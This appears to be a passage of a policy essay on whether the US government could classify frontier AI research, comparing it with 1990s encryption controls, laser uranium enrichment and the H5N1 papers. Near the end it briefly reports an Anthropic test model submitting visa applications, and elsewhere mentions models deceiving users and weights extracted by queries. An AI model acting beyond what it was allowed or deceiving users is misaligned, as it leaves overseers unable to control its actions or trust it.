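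Export limits were harder to avoid, because companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. For much of the 1990s, they could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher tried enough of them to break an encrypted message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

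The export limits cost American companies more as people started to shop and bank online. Companies had to weaken the encryption in their products or make a separate version for export, while foreign competitors could sell strong encryption to the same customers. The administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover the keys, but few were satisfied. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries, usually after a single technical review.

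The lawsuits by Bernstein and Junger added to the pressure, but the commercial case against the rules was already strong. The rules could slow the spread of American software and may have helped the NSA read some foreign messages for a few more years, but they could not make the underlying mathematics secret again.

### Laser enrichment of uranium

Nuclear technology is the only field in which the government has classified a private company's invention and kept it classified. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and most reactors need a higher concentration. Enrichment raises the concentration to make reactor fuel, and can raise it much further to make material for a bomb.

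The government had been uneasy about private enrichment research since 1960, when several American companies asked to work on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed. According to a history by Richard Hewlett, published with the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, the Atomic Energy Commission found it hard to refuse because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and a ban would have put American companies at a disadvantage. The commission gave the American companies permits with security rules. Later in the decade it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and Quist reports that all four complied.

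The commission was not fully sure of its legal powers. From 1964, its staff tried to write a regulation that expressly covered private nuclear data. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had meant to give the commission such broad authority, and the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. The commission set the regulation aside in 1969.

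That year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the commission about its research on using lasers to start nuclear fusion. The work could also have helped weapons designers. The commission went back to negotiating contracts in which it paid nothing but the company accepted controls on its data. Although the Atomic Energy Act supported its authority, the commission preferred to get a company's agreement.

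In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on ways to separate isotopes, such as the different types of uranium, to report a process once they had demonstrated it. Quist points out that this made an exception to the born-secret rule, because research on new separation methods could stay unclassified until it showed a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities of nuclear material. Companies could therefore explore an idea openly, but they risked losing control of it when it became valuable.

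The best-known example is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, and the American company USEC later acquired it. In June 2001, the Energy Department classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reports that the owners would not contest the decision and quotes an official who called the way it was reached "non-adversarial".

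SILEX does not appear to be the only case of its kind, though it is sometimes described that way. Secrecy News once made that claim and later corrected it. The head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered at least one other private technology, which resembled a method of separating uranium vapour with lasers. A former head of the office recalled that officials had also considered some of KMS's fusion technology classified in the early 1970s. The total still appears to be small, but the department did not require public notices until 1998, so a company that quietly agreed to secrecy before then might have left little trace.

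Companies tried to sell SILEX's product even though the technology was classified. A later FAS article reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a laser enrichment plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, but GE-Hitachi never built it. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December that the commission had just licensed another in Paducah, Kentucky. Secrecy may have contributed to the long delay, but demand for enriched uranium also fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

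Secrecy has caused some practical difficulties, partly because the inventors were foreign. Bartlett's *Summary of Meeting with the Department of State and Department of Energy* describes a 2018 meeting about which foreign nationals should have access to Restricted Data owned by Global Laser Enrichment, the company behind the Paducah plant. The regulator's staff had also visited the developer's headquarters in Australia.

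The owners had little reason to fight classification. They would need a federal licence to build an enrichment plant, so they had to avoid a long dispute with the government. Secrecy also kept the process from their competitors. A power company does not need to know how its supplier enriched the uranium it buys, so the owners could keep the process classified and still sell the uranium.

### The bird flu papers

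In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The National Institutes of Health, the main American agency for medical research, funded both teams.

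The teams submitted their papers to Science and Nature. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not force the journals to comply. They delayed publication, but wanted the government to find a way to share the withheld details with scientists who needed them to watch for dangerous strains in the wild.

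In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind. The pause, which lasted about a year, did not settle whether the existing papers should be published.

Officials had funded the work as open research and did not classify the papers. They also failed to produce a workable system for sharing the details with selected scientists, which would have had to reach laboratories in many countries, including countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

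The American board changed its advice in March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new information about the risks and benefits. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government took the most forceful legal step by requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science. American officials had more influence over later experiments than over the finished papers, because they could withhold funding. In October 2014 they stopped funding new research that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and the halt lasted until December 2017.

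### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI research. The entries are rough, especially for commercial demand.

| Case | People involved | Foreign competition | Government funding | Commercial demand | Legal power to restrict it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cryptography, 1977–82 | A few dozen researchers | Moderate | Substantial | Small but growing | Patent secrecy orders and unclear export rules | Orders withdrawn; voluntary review |
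| Encryption products, 1990s | Thousands of programmers | Strong | Small share | Very high | Export licences | Most limits dropped in 2000 |
| Laser enrichment | A few companies | Limited, though Australians invented SILEX | Little for SILEX itself | High, but from few buyers | Atomic Energy Act | Classified without a court fight |
| H5N1 research, 2011–12 | A small field | Leading work in several countries | Substantial | Very low | Funding conditions; otherwise advice | Published after several months |
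| Frontier AI research | Thousands of researchers | Strong, especially from China | Small share at the leading companies | Very high | No general power over private research | No known classification |

Few people studied cryptography in the 1970s or H5N1 in 2011, yet attempts to keep that research secret failed, so a small field is not enough to make secrecy work. Government funding is not enough either. It gave officials a say in Adleman's grant and let them halt virus research in 2014, but it did not stop the H5N1 papers from being published. Secrecy did work for laser enrichment, where a clear statute applied to a handful of companies that could still make money while keeping their work secret.

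Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and all four are publicly known. Any research that was kept completely secret would be missing from the list.

Frontier AI has most in common with encryption in the 1990s. Many people understand the basic science, foreign companies sell competing products, and customers worldwide want them. American companies would therefore have strong reasons to fight restrictions that applied only to them. However, AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret, so the government would have more left to protect than it did with strong encryption, whose mathematics was already public.

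AI also resembles uranium enrichment in some ways. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they need big data centres that officials can easily find. They can also sell a model's answers without revealing how they trained it, much as an enrichment company sells fuel without revealing its process. Classifying training methods might therefore hurt sales less than classifying the weights, if enough of a company's researchers could get security clearances. But AI companies don't need a federal licence to operate, so they have less reason than an enrichment company to accept secrecy without contesting it.

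Research that uses AI to break codes is closer to 1970s cryptography, because the NSA has a direct interest in the results and the expertise to judge them. The agency has again relied on voluntary cooperation, although Castro thinks the rules it was considering in late 2026 could become the most significant American controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s.

Extending voluntary review to the rest of frontier AI would be much harder. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the cryptography system might not suit other sciences, because few fields had both a small research community and an agency that used the research in its own work. An official reviewing a new training method would have to predict what a much larger model trained with it could do, and no federal agency is known to train models as capable as those of the leading companies.

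## Would secrecy keep the research from rivals, and at what cost?

Even if officials could tell which AI research was dangerous, classifying it would help only if it kept the research from rivals. Classification would probably stop some American methods from reaching China, but Chinese companies could still learn from models on public sale or make the same discoveries themselves. American companies would also lose time, staff and customers.

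### How knowledge leaves a laboratory

The most damaging leak would be the theft of a model's weights, because the thief would gain the model's abilities without paying for the research or training, and could then modify it. Helen Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she estimates that a leading model's files take up several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible. None of the thefts she lists involved a frontier model's weights.

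Training methods are much easier to take. Toner says they often amount to a few sentences in a document or chat message. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, for taking confidential files from Google, many about its AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from a supplier, Mercor, which provides training data to leading American companies.

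Researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs, and some methods are published. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Chinese laboratories have used it since.

Companies can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. According to Toner, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges of this kind. The new model learns to give similar answers using different weights, so AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) is misleading when it describes distillation as a way to partly reconstruct a model's weights. Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese companies but is probably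 not the main reason they keep up.

Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first, and published the training method. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of R1 was independent work.

Scher notes, however, that many methods work in small experiments but fail in large models, so a laboratory needs a lot of computing power to find out which are worth using. News that an American company had tested a method successfully could save a Chinese laboratory that computing power, even if its researchers had already thought of the method.

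The table compares what classification and strong company security could do about each route.

| Route | Classification | Strong company security |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Would make it much harder | Could make it much harder, but a top intelligence agency might still succeed |
| Theft of methods from files and messages | Would make it harder | Could make it harder |
| Staff who move | Would forbid them to share what they know | Could limit what each person learns, with contracts covering the rest |
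| Published papers | Would stop American papers on the classified methods | Could stop the company's own papers |
| Distillation | Would stop it only by taking the model off public sale | Could catch some of it by watching for suspicious accounts |
| Independent discovery | No effect on foreign laboratories | No effect |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

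The gap in hacking ability between leading closed models and models that anyone can download seems to have narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that two downloadable Chinese models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

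In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading public American models in one set of tests of front-end coding (building what a website's users see). It did much worse than the best American models in government tests of hacking ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the coding result as the end of the American advantage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

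In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hurt Chinese laboratories. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but that figure does not translate directly into months.

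These estimates all compare models that companies have released. American companies keep stronger models to themselves, so their lead in research may be longer. The estimates also can't show how Chinese companies caught up. Secrecy could lengthen the lead considerably if those companies mostly relied on stolen methods, but it would add little if they mostly relied on their own research and on published work.

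### The case for secrecy

The best argument for classification is that the companies probably cannot protect their research from a determined government. Toner cites a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that frontier AI companies could make many security improvements immediately but would need to invest heavily over the longer term. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable intelligence agencies could use a staff of more than 1,000 to hack a company, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware over several years. They could also measure a data centre's power use for clues about the model inside.

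Aschenbrenner pointed out that companies lack the government's power to vet staff intensively and to threaten leakers with prison.

Secrecy also would not have to last long to be useful. Better methods soon replace old ones, so a method that leaks after a year may no longer matter. Suppose stolen research lets Chinese companies catch up in seven months instead of twelve. Stopping the theft would give American companies five more months of lead. If the research made models much better at hacking, software companies could use that time to fix flaws before rivals had a model that could find them.

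A short lead could also grow. AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, and Toner describes the fear that this could start a runaway cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. She raises this fear as a reason for companies to be more open about their progress, but if the cycle is real, a laboratory that entered it a few months early might pull far ahead.

### Evidence from secret patents

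Two studies of patent secrecy orders give some idea of whether forced secrecy works and what harm it does. The first covers the Second World War, when the Patent Office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25 filed. Cryptography and radar were among the fields most affected. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications from government records. To see whether the secrets had stayed out of public view, he tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. He concludes that the policy worked, because words from the secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when officials began lifting most of the orders.

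That is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but little evidence about whether spies learned of them. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the atomic bomb during the war without publishing any of it. Gross also left the bomb project's patents out of his analysis because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

The orders hurt the companies that received them. Gross compared how likely companies were to patent in a field before and after the war, based on the share of their wartime applications in that field that had become secret. Going from almost none to all of the applications being secret cut a company's chance of patenting in that field by about 27 percentage points in the late 1940s and about 25 points in the late 1950s. The drop was much larger for small companies, at 67 points in the late 1940s, but Gross found no clear effect on companies with wartime government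 research contracts.

Later inventors also seem to have built less on inventions that stayed secret longer. Among companies without those contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, after Gross allowed for differences between fields and years. The difference was largest for citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, a large chemical company, compared with about 10% of terms from other patents.

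Gross could not tell for certain whether companies had stopped inventing in a field or only stopped applying for patents. The effect on American technology as a whole may also have been small, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war.

The second study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), covers peacetime. It started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Other inventors cannot cite a patent they have never seen, so the researchers looked at the older patents that each secret invention had built on. They matched these with similar older patents that had led to a published invention. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the secrecy orders began.

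When secrecy orders lasted at least three years, the older patents that the secret inventions built on received about 40% fewer new citations while the orders were in force. The gap did not close in the five years after the inventions were published. A statistical model better suited to citation counts put the reduction at 29%, so its exact size is uncertain. Orders of less than a year had no clear effect, which supports the finding because they would rarely have delayed publication.

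The effect appeared only among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think nearby inventors may have learned similar things without reading the patent. Many leading AI laboratories are in or near San Francisco, so secrecy might do less to stop knowledge spreading between them than to keep it from distant universities. But the researchers counted only citations by American inventors, and neither study measured whether secrecy held back foreign rivals, which is its main purpose.

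Both studies may also overstate how much classification would harm AI research. They compare secrecy with patents that anyone can read, but AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy. Still, classification could stop a company from sharing a method with all its own researchers or using it in a product, both of which it can do with a trade secret.

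### Who could still do the work?

Many AI researchers would have trouble getting a security clearance. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, judging by where they took their first degree. Many of them work in China, so the share at American laboratories is probably lower, and some of those in the United States have become citizens. Even so, American laboratories would lose many people they rely on if the work required clearances.

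Researchers who qualified for clearance would have to wait for a standard background check, which can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. A seven-month wait before a laboratory's researchers could return to their projects would be as long as the average American lead. Officials could shorten the delay by granting temporary clearances or by starting with a small team.

Secure computers would be another bottleneck. The government does not appear to publish how much AI computing power it has approved for classified work. One classified supercomputer, Venado at Los Alamos, runs an OpenAI model and has about 2,500 advanced Nvidia AI chips, while the largest commercial data centres for training AI have hundreds of thousands. The government could approve some of those data centres for secret work, but would first have to cut them off from outside networks and check their hardware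 for tampering.

These obstacles are serious for a plan to classify everything a laboratory does, but much less so for a plan to classify one method. Many useful methods take little computing power to invent, so a few dozen cleared researchers could develop one on a small secure cluster, though they would need a much larger secure cluster to test it in a frontier model. The obstacles could also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people would need clearances. They therefore help explain why the government has not classified whole laboratories, but not why it has apparently not classified any individual method.

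### The cost in time and customers

Secrecy could also slow the researchers who remained. In Aschenbrenner's example of a 10% slowdown, American laboratories would lose a little over a month of progress each year, which would be worthwhile if secrecy delayed Chinese laboratories by more than that. If the slowdown were one third, American laboratories would lose four months a year. Chinese laboratories would then close a seven-month gap in less than two years if they kept their present pace.

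Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but a strict need-to-know rule could push the number well above 10% if researchers needed approval each time they wanted to see another team's data or training code. Some researchers might also leave. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

A company that had to stop selling a model because its weights were classified would lose revenue it needs to develop the next one. Foreign customers could turn to Chinese models. When Kimi K3 was released, it cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to let anyone download it.

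Classifying only the training methods would avoid most of the commercial damage, but Chinese companies could still distil the models. To stop distillation completely, the government would have to end sales of the models.

### The cost to outside safety research

People outside AI companies need some information about frontier models to judge whether the models are safe. Toner wants companies to share the results of risk tests, the goals they train their models to follow, their reasons for thinking their precautions are adequate, and data on how far they have automated their own research. She argues that very little of this would help a competitor.

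Officials could classify training methods and leave this safety information public, but the two can be hard to separate. An outside researcher who needs to know why a model deceives its users may have to see how the company trained it. Outside experts would also want to examine a test showing that a model can break into power stations, which is the kind of result officials would most want to hide.

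Toner suggests that companies give some sensitive results only to the government and let independent auditors examine other results on company premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the research were classified, auditors could still do this work, but they would need clearances and the government's permission. Classification would shut out most academics and foreign experts. Even cleared auditors could not publish their evidence for other researchers to check.

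Outsiders sometimes find security problems too. AI Frontiers notes that researchers worked out how to extract part of an OpenAI model using only queries. If studying such models required a clearance, fewer people would look for the weaknesses that foreign spies want to exploit.

### Security without classification

A company could get much of the protection that classification would give its weights without having them classified. The RAND researchers set out five levels of security, from one that stops amateur hackers to one that could resist the most capable governments. Sella Nevo, the lead researcher, told AI Frontiers that even the highest level would not require a whole company to work in sealed rooms. Most staff do not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

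Some of the measures come from the intelligence agencies. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and watching staff more closely for unusual behaviour. An AI company could do the same, and could also keep its most valuable weights on isolated computers and check its hardware for tampering. Toner wants the government to share intelligence about threats with the companies. It could do this through a few security staff with clearances at each company, while the research stayed unclassified.

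The highest level of protection may not be possible for a model sold to the public. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody could extract its weights. Classification would solve this only by taking the model offline, which a company could also choose to do.

Security without classification is weaker at protecting methods, because they are easy to remember. Companies can limit how many people know each one, and the law already punishes people who steal trade secrets, as Ding's conviction shows. But much of what a researcher knows is general skill that they may lawfully take to a new job, and a company may struggle to prove that a former employee passed on a particular idea. Classification would make the legal duty clearer and the penalties heavier. But researchers would still know what they had already learned, and some of the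 foreign researchers who lost access to their work might take that knowledge to a rival abroad.

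## Have officials decided that AI is not a weapon?

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has publicly decided that AI is not a weapon. Officials in both have called AI vital to military power but have mostly treated it as a general technology that private companies should keep building and selling.

An official could hold any of three beliefs about AI. The first is that AI is an ordinary commercial technology, like accounting software. An official who believed this would remove rules and let companies sell whatever they liked.

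Another view is that AI is a general technology with a few dangerous uses that the government can restrict separately. Governments treat chemistry this way, banning nerve agents but letting companies make paint. An official with this view would test whether models help people make weapons, keep the details of those tests secret, and leave most research alone.

The last view is that AI is a decisive weapon, and that the first country to master it could dominate the others. An official who believed this would want to control who used the best models, even among American customers and allied governments.

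### The Biden administration's view

The fullest public account of the Biden administration's view is the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued in October 2024. He called AI "an era-defining technology" with growing relevance to national security. He noted that American security agencies had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but that the latest advances in AI had come mostly from outside government. He thought AI might become more general-purpose as it grew more powerful.

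Many of his instructions were aimed at particular dangers. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. The NSA would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers. The National Science Foundation would bring universities and journals together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models that someone could misuse.

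Other instructions from Biden would make little sense for a decisive weapon. He made it a national security priority to help skilled foreigners come to the United States and work on AI, because the industry depended on them. Strict clearance rules would have kept many of them out of the research. He also told the National Science Foundation to share computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and trusted foreign collaborators.

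Biden wanted to keep training methods from other countries. He told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider, when reviewing a deal, whether it would give foreigners access to AI training techniques or better algorithms. The hypothetical laboratory's cheaper training method would clearly be such a technique. A foreign company might therefore have had trouble buying the laboratory, but the laboratory could still have published the method.

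If Andreessen's story is accurate, some officials in the same administration had a harsher view than the memorandum suggests.

### Trump's first year

In January 2025, days after taking office, Trump told officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes his early policy as a hands-off approach, adopted because the White House thought it was the best way to beat China.

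Vice President JD Vance gave one of the most commercial descriptions of AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House repeated the line in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI), and Marco Rubio (national security) signed in July.

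They predicted that AI would bring new materials, drugs, forms of education and works of art, and likened it to the "general-purpose technologies of the past" that had needed new infrastructure. They wanted American companies to sell chips, models and applications to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The United States also sells fighter jets to its allies, but it doesn't let the manufacturers decide whether to give away the blueprints, whereas these officials let each AI developer decide whether anyone could download its models.

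But Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio saw AI as more than a commercial technology. They wrote that the country with the largest AI industry would gain "broad economic and military benefits", and they opened the plan with Trump's prediction that technologies such as AI could change the global balance of power. They also warned that the most powerful models might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

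Their remedies targeted those specific risks. Commerce Department experts would test models, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their customers, and export controls would keep advanced chips from adversaries. The government would also help AI companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. The three advisers expected the risks in American models to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. If they were right, secrecy would have given the United States little extra time.

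In November 2025, the White House also promoted AI as a tool for scientists. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan for the Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons, to speed up scientific discovery with the computers and data of its national laboratories.

### Military language in 2026

Trump's language became more military in June 2026, when he replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that AI would be among the technologies that most transformed national security in American history, and he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary.

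This is the closest that either president's published policy comes to describing a decisive weapon. But Trump expected the advantage to come from using AI well, and he told the security agencies to get it mainly by buying commercial models from several suppliers. He also wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to soldiers and spies, so he told agencies to buy commercial models faster. If he had thought those models were decisive weapons, he could have tried to close the gap by taking the best ones off the market.

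Trump also ordered a new version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Vance had spoken about safeguards for such weapons at the Air Force Academy a few days earlier, according to ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. So officials do talk about AI weapons, but they usually mean drones or missiles that AI helps to control. The model that controls such a weapon could be closely related to one that answers customers' emails.

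In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the agreements as a way to give soldiers direct access to advanced AI. As with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, the companies can keep selling the same models to everyone else.

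The June memorandum does treat AI companies a little like weapons makers. Trump told agencies to offer them help vetting staff and guarding data centres, and technical support like what defence contractors receive. But he offered this help only to "willing" companies. In Executive Order 14409, from the same month, the White House (2026) also promised to work with the industry and protect its inventions from theft.

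Some of the change in tone may reflect the audience. The Action Plan was written largely for companies and the public, while the June memorandum was addressed to the security agencies. Biden's memorandum is therefore a better comparison for the June one. In their memorandums, both presidents called AI transformative, told agencies to use commercial models, and provided for a classified annex, where officials may have expressed stronger views.

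Outside government, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to a technology that people see as a strategic national asset. But a strategic asset need not be a weapon. Oil fields and ports are also strategic, and the government does not classify how they work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of coordinating AI policy. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence" and said many people thought it was bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. These comparisons are with general technologies rather than the atomic bomb.

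Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Three other officials help him lead it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Vance, Sacks and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the other members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

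The White House AI task force appears to have a remit broader than security, although Trump put an intelligence chief, Clayton, in charge of it. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Trump also wants it to consult consumers and religious organisations, which would be unlikely if it were planning a secret weapons programme.

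The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its work should therefore finish around 12 February 2027. By then it has to set out AI's risks and opportunities and define what the federal government is responsible for.

At the same meeting, it asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and control of models and accountability for them. The government might be able to isolate most of these dangers and leave the rest of AI alone.

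The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That week the task force's leaders had warned AI companies to report incidents promptly, and Michael is to build a system for reporting hacks and other problems. Their first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, had little to do with weapons.

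In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says that self-regulation by AI companies can be effective, but that he thinks safety and security also require government involvement. He is only one former official, but his view suggests that working at a secretive agency does not always lead people to distrust private developers.

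The table sorts the main public statements by the belief they support.

| Statement | Ordinary commercial technology | General technology with some dangerous uses | Decisive weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum under Biden, October 2024 | Little support | Tests for particular dangers; welcome for foreign researchers | Warning about losing America's technological edge |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Warning that regulation would paralyse a promising technology | None in the quoted remark | None in the quoted remark |
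| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fewer rules; more sales abroad | Model tests and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | Talk of dominance and the balance of power |
| White House memorandum under Trump, June 2026 | Buying from several commercial suppliers | Updated policy on autonomous weapons | Promise of a "decisive" advantage |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Promise to prevent overregulation | Study of cyber, biological and control risks | An intelligence chief in charge |

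Overall, the evidence best supports the middle belief. Officials talk about AI as a decisive weapon mostly when they state ambitions, while their practical instructions deal with buying AI, testing it and protecting it from theft.

### How much does the lack of classification reveal?

Official statements are mixed, but officials have not publicly classified any company's frontier AI research, which may suggest that they don't think it is a weapon. The more likely they would be to classify the research if they did think so, the stronger this evidence is.

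An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that officials see AI as a decisive weapon. If officials do see it that way, suppose there is a 70% chance that they would still classify nothing, because legal and practical barriers might stop them. If they hold either of the milder beliefs, suppose that chance is 98%, because they would have little reason to classify AI research.

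In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, 100 see AI as a decisive weapon, and 70 of those classify nothing. Of the other 100, 98 classify nothing. So 168 governments classify nothing, and 70 of them, or about 42%, see AI as a decisive weapon. The outsider should therefore lower the estimate only slightly, from 50% to 42%.

Without the barriers, governments that saw AI as a decisive weapon would usually act. If only 10 of those 100 governments failed to act, 108 governments would classify nothing, and only 10 of them, about 9%, would see AI as a decisive weapon. Inaction would then be strong evidence that officials did not see it as one.

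Outsiders can infer even less from apparent inaction when governments can classify research secretly. Suppose that, with the barriers in place, 30 of the 100 governments that see a weapon classify something, but 10 of those 30 hide it. Then 80 of the 100 would appear to have done nothing, and the outsider's estimate would fall only to about 45%.

| Invented case | See a weapon and appear to classify nothing | See no decisive weapon and appear to classify nothing | Outsider's new estimate that officials see a weapon |
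|---|---|---|---|
| Strong barriers | 70 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 42% |
| No barriers | 10 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 9% |
| Strong barriers and some hidden classification | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 45% |

Officials probably face strong barriers to classifying frontier AI research, because existing law gives them no general power to classify privately funded research. They can much more easily classify work that companies do under government contracts. If officials saw AI as a decisive weapon, they could offer companies large classified contracts to develop it. A lack of such contracts would therefore be better evidence than a lack of classification that officials don't see AI this way, if outsiders could be sure that no such contracts existed.

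The outsider's estimate also depends on how long officials have gone without classifying the research. Suppose they had a new chance to act each year, with the same odds as in the first case. After three years without classification, the estimate would fall from 50% to about 27%. But the years may not be independent. If the same missing law stops officials every year, the third year of inaction adds almost nothing to what the first year showed. Over a longer period, though, officials who were convinced that AI was a decisive weapon would have more time to ask Congress for that law, so a long period without classification is somewhat more informative than a short one.

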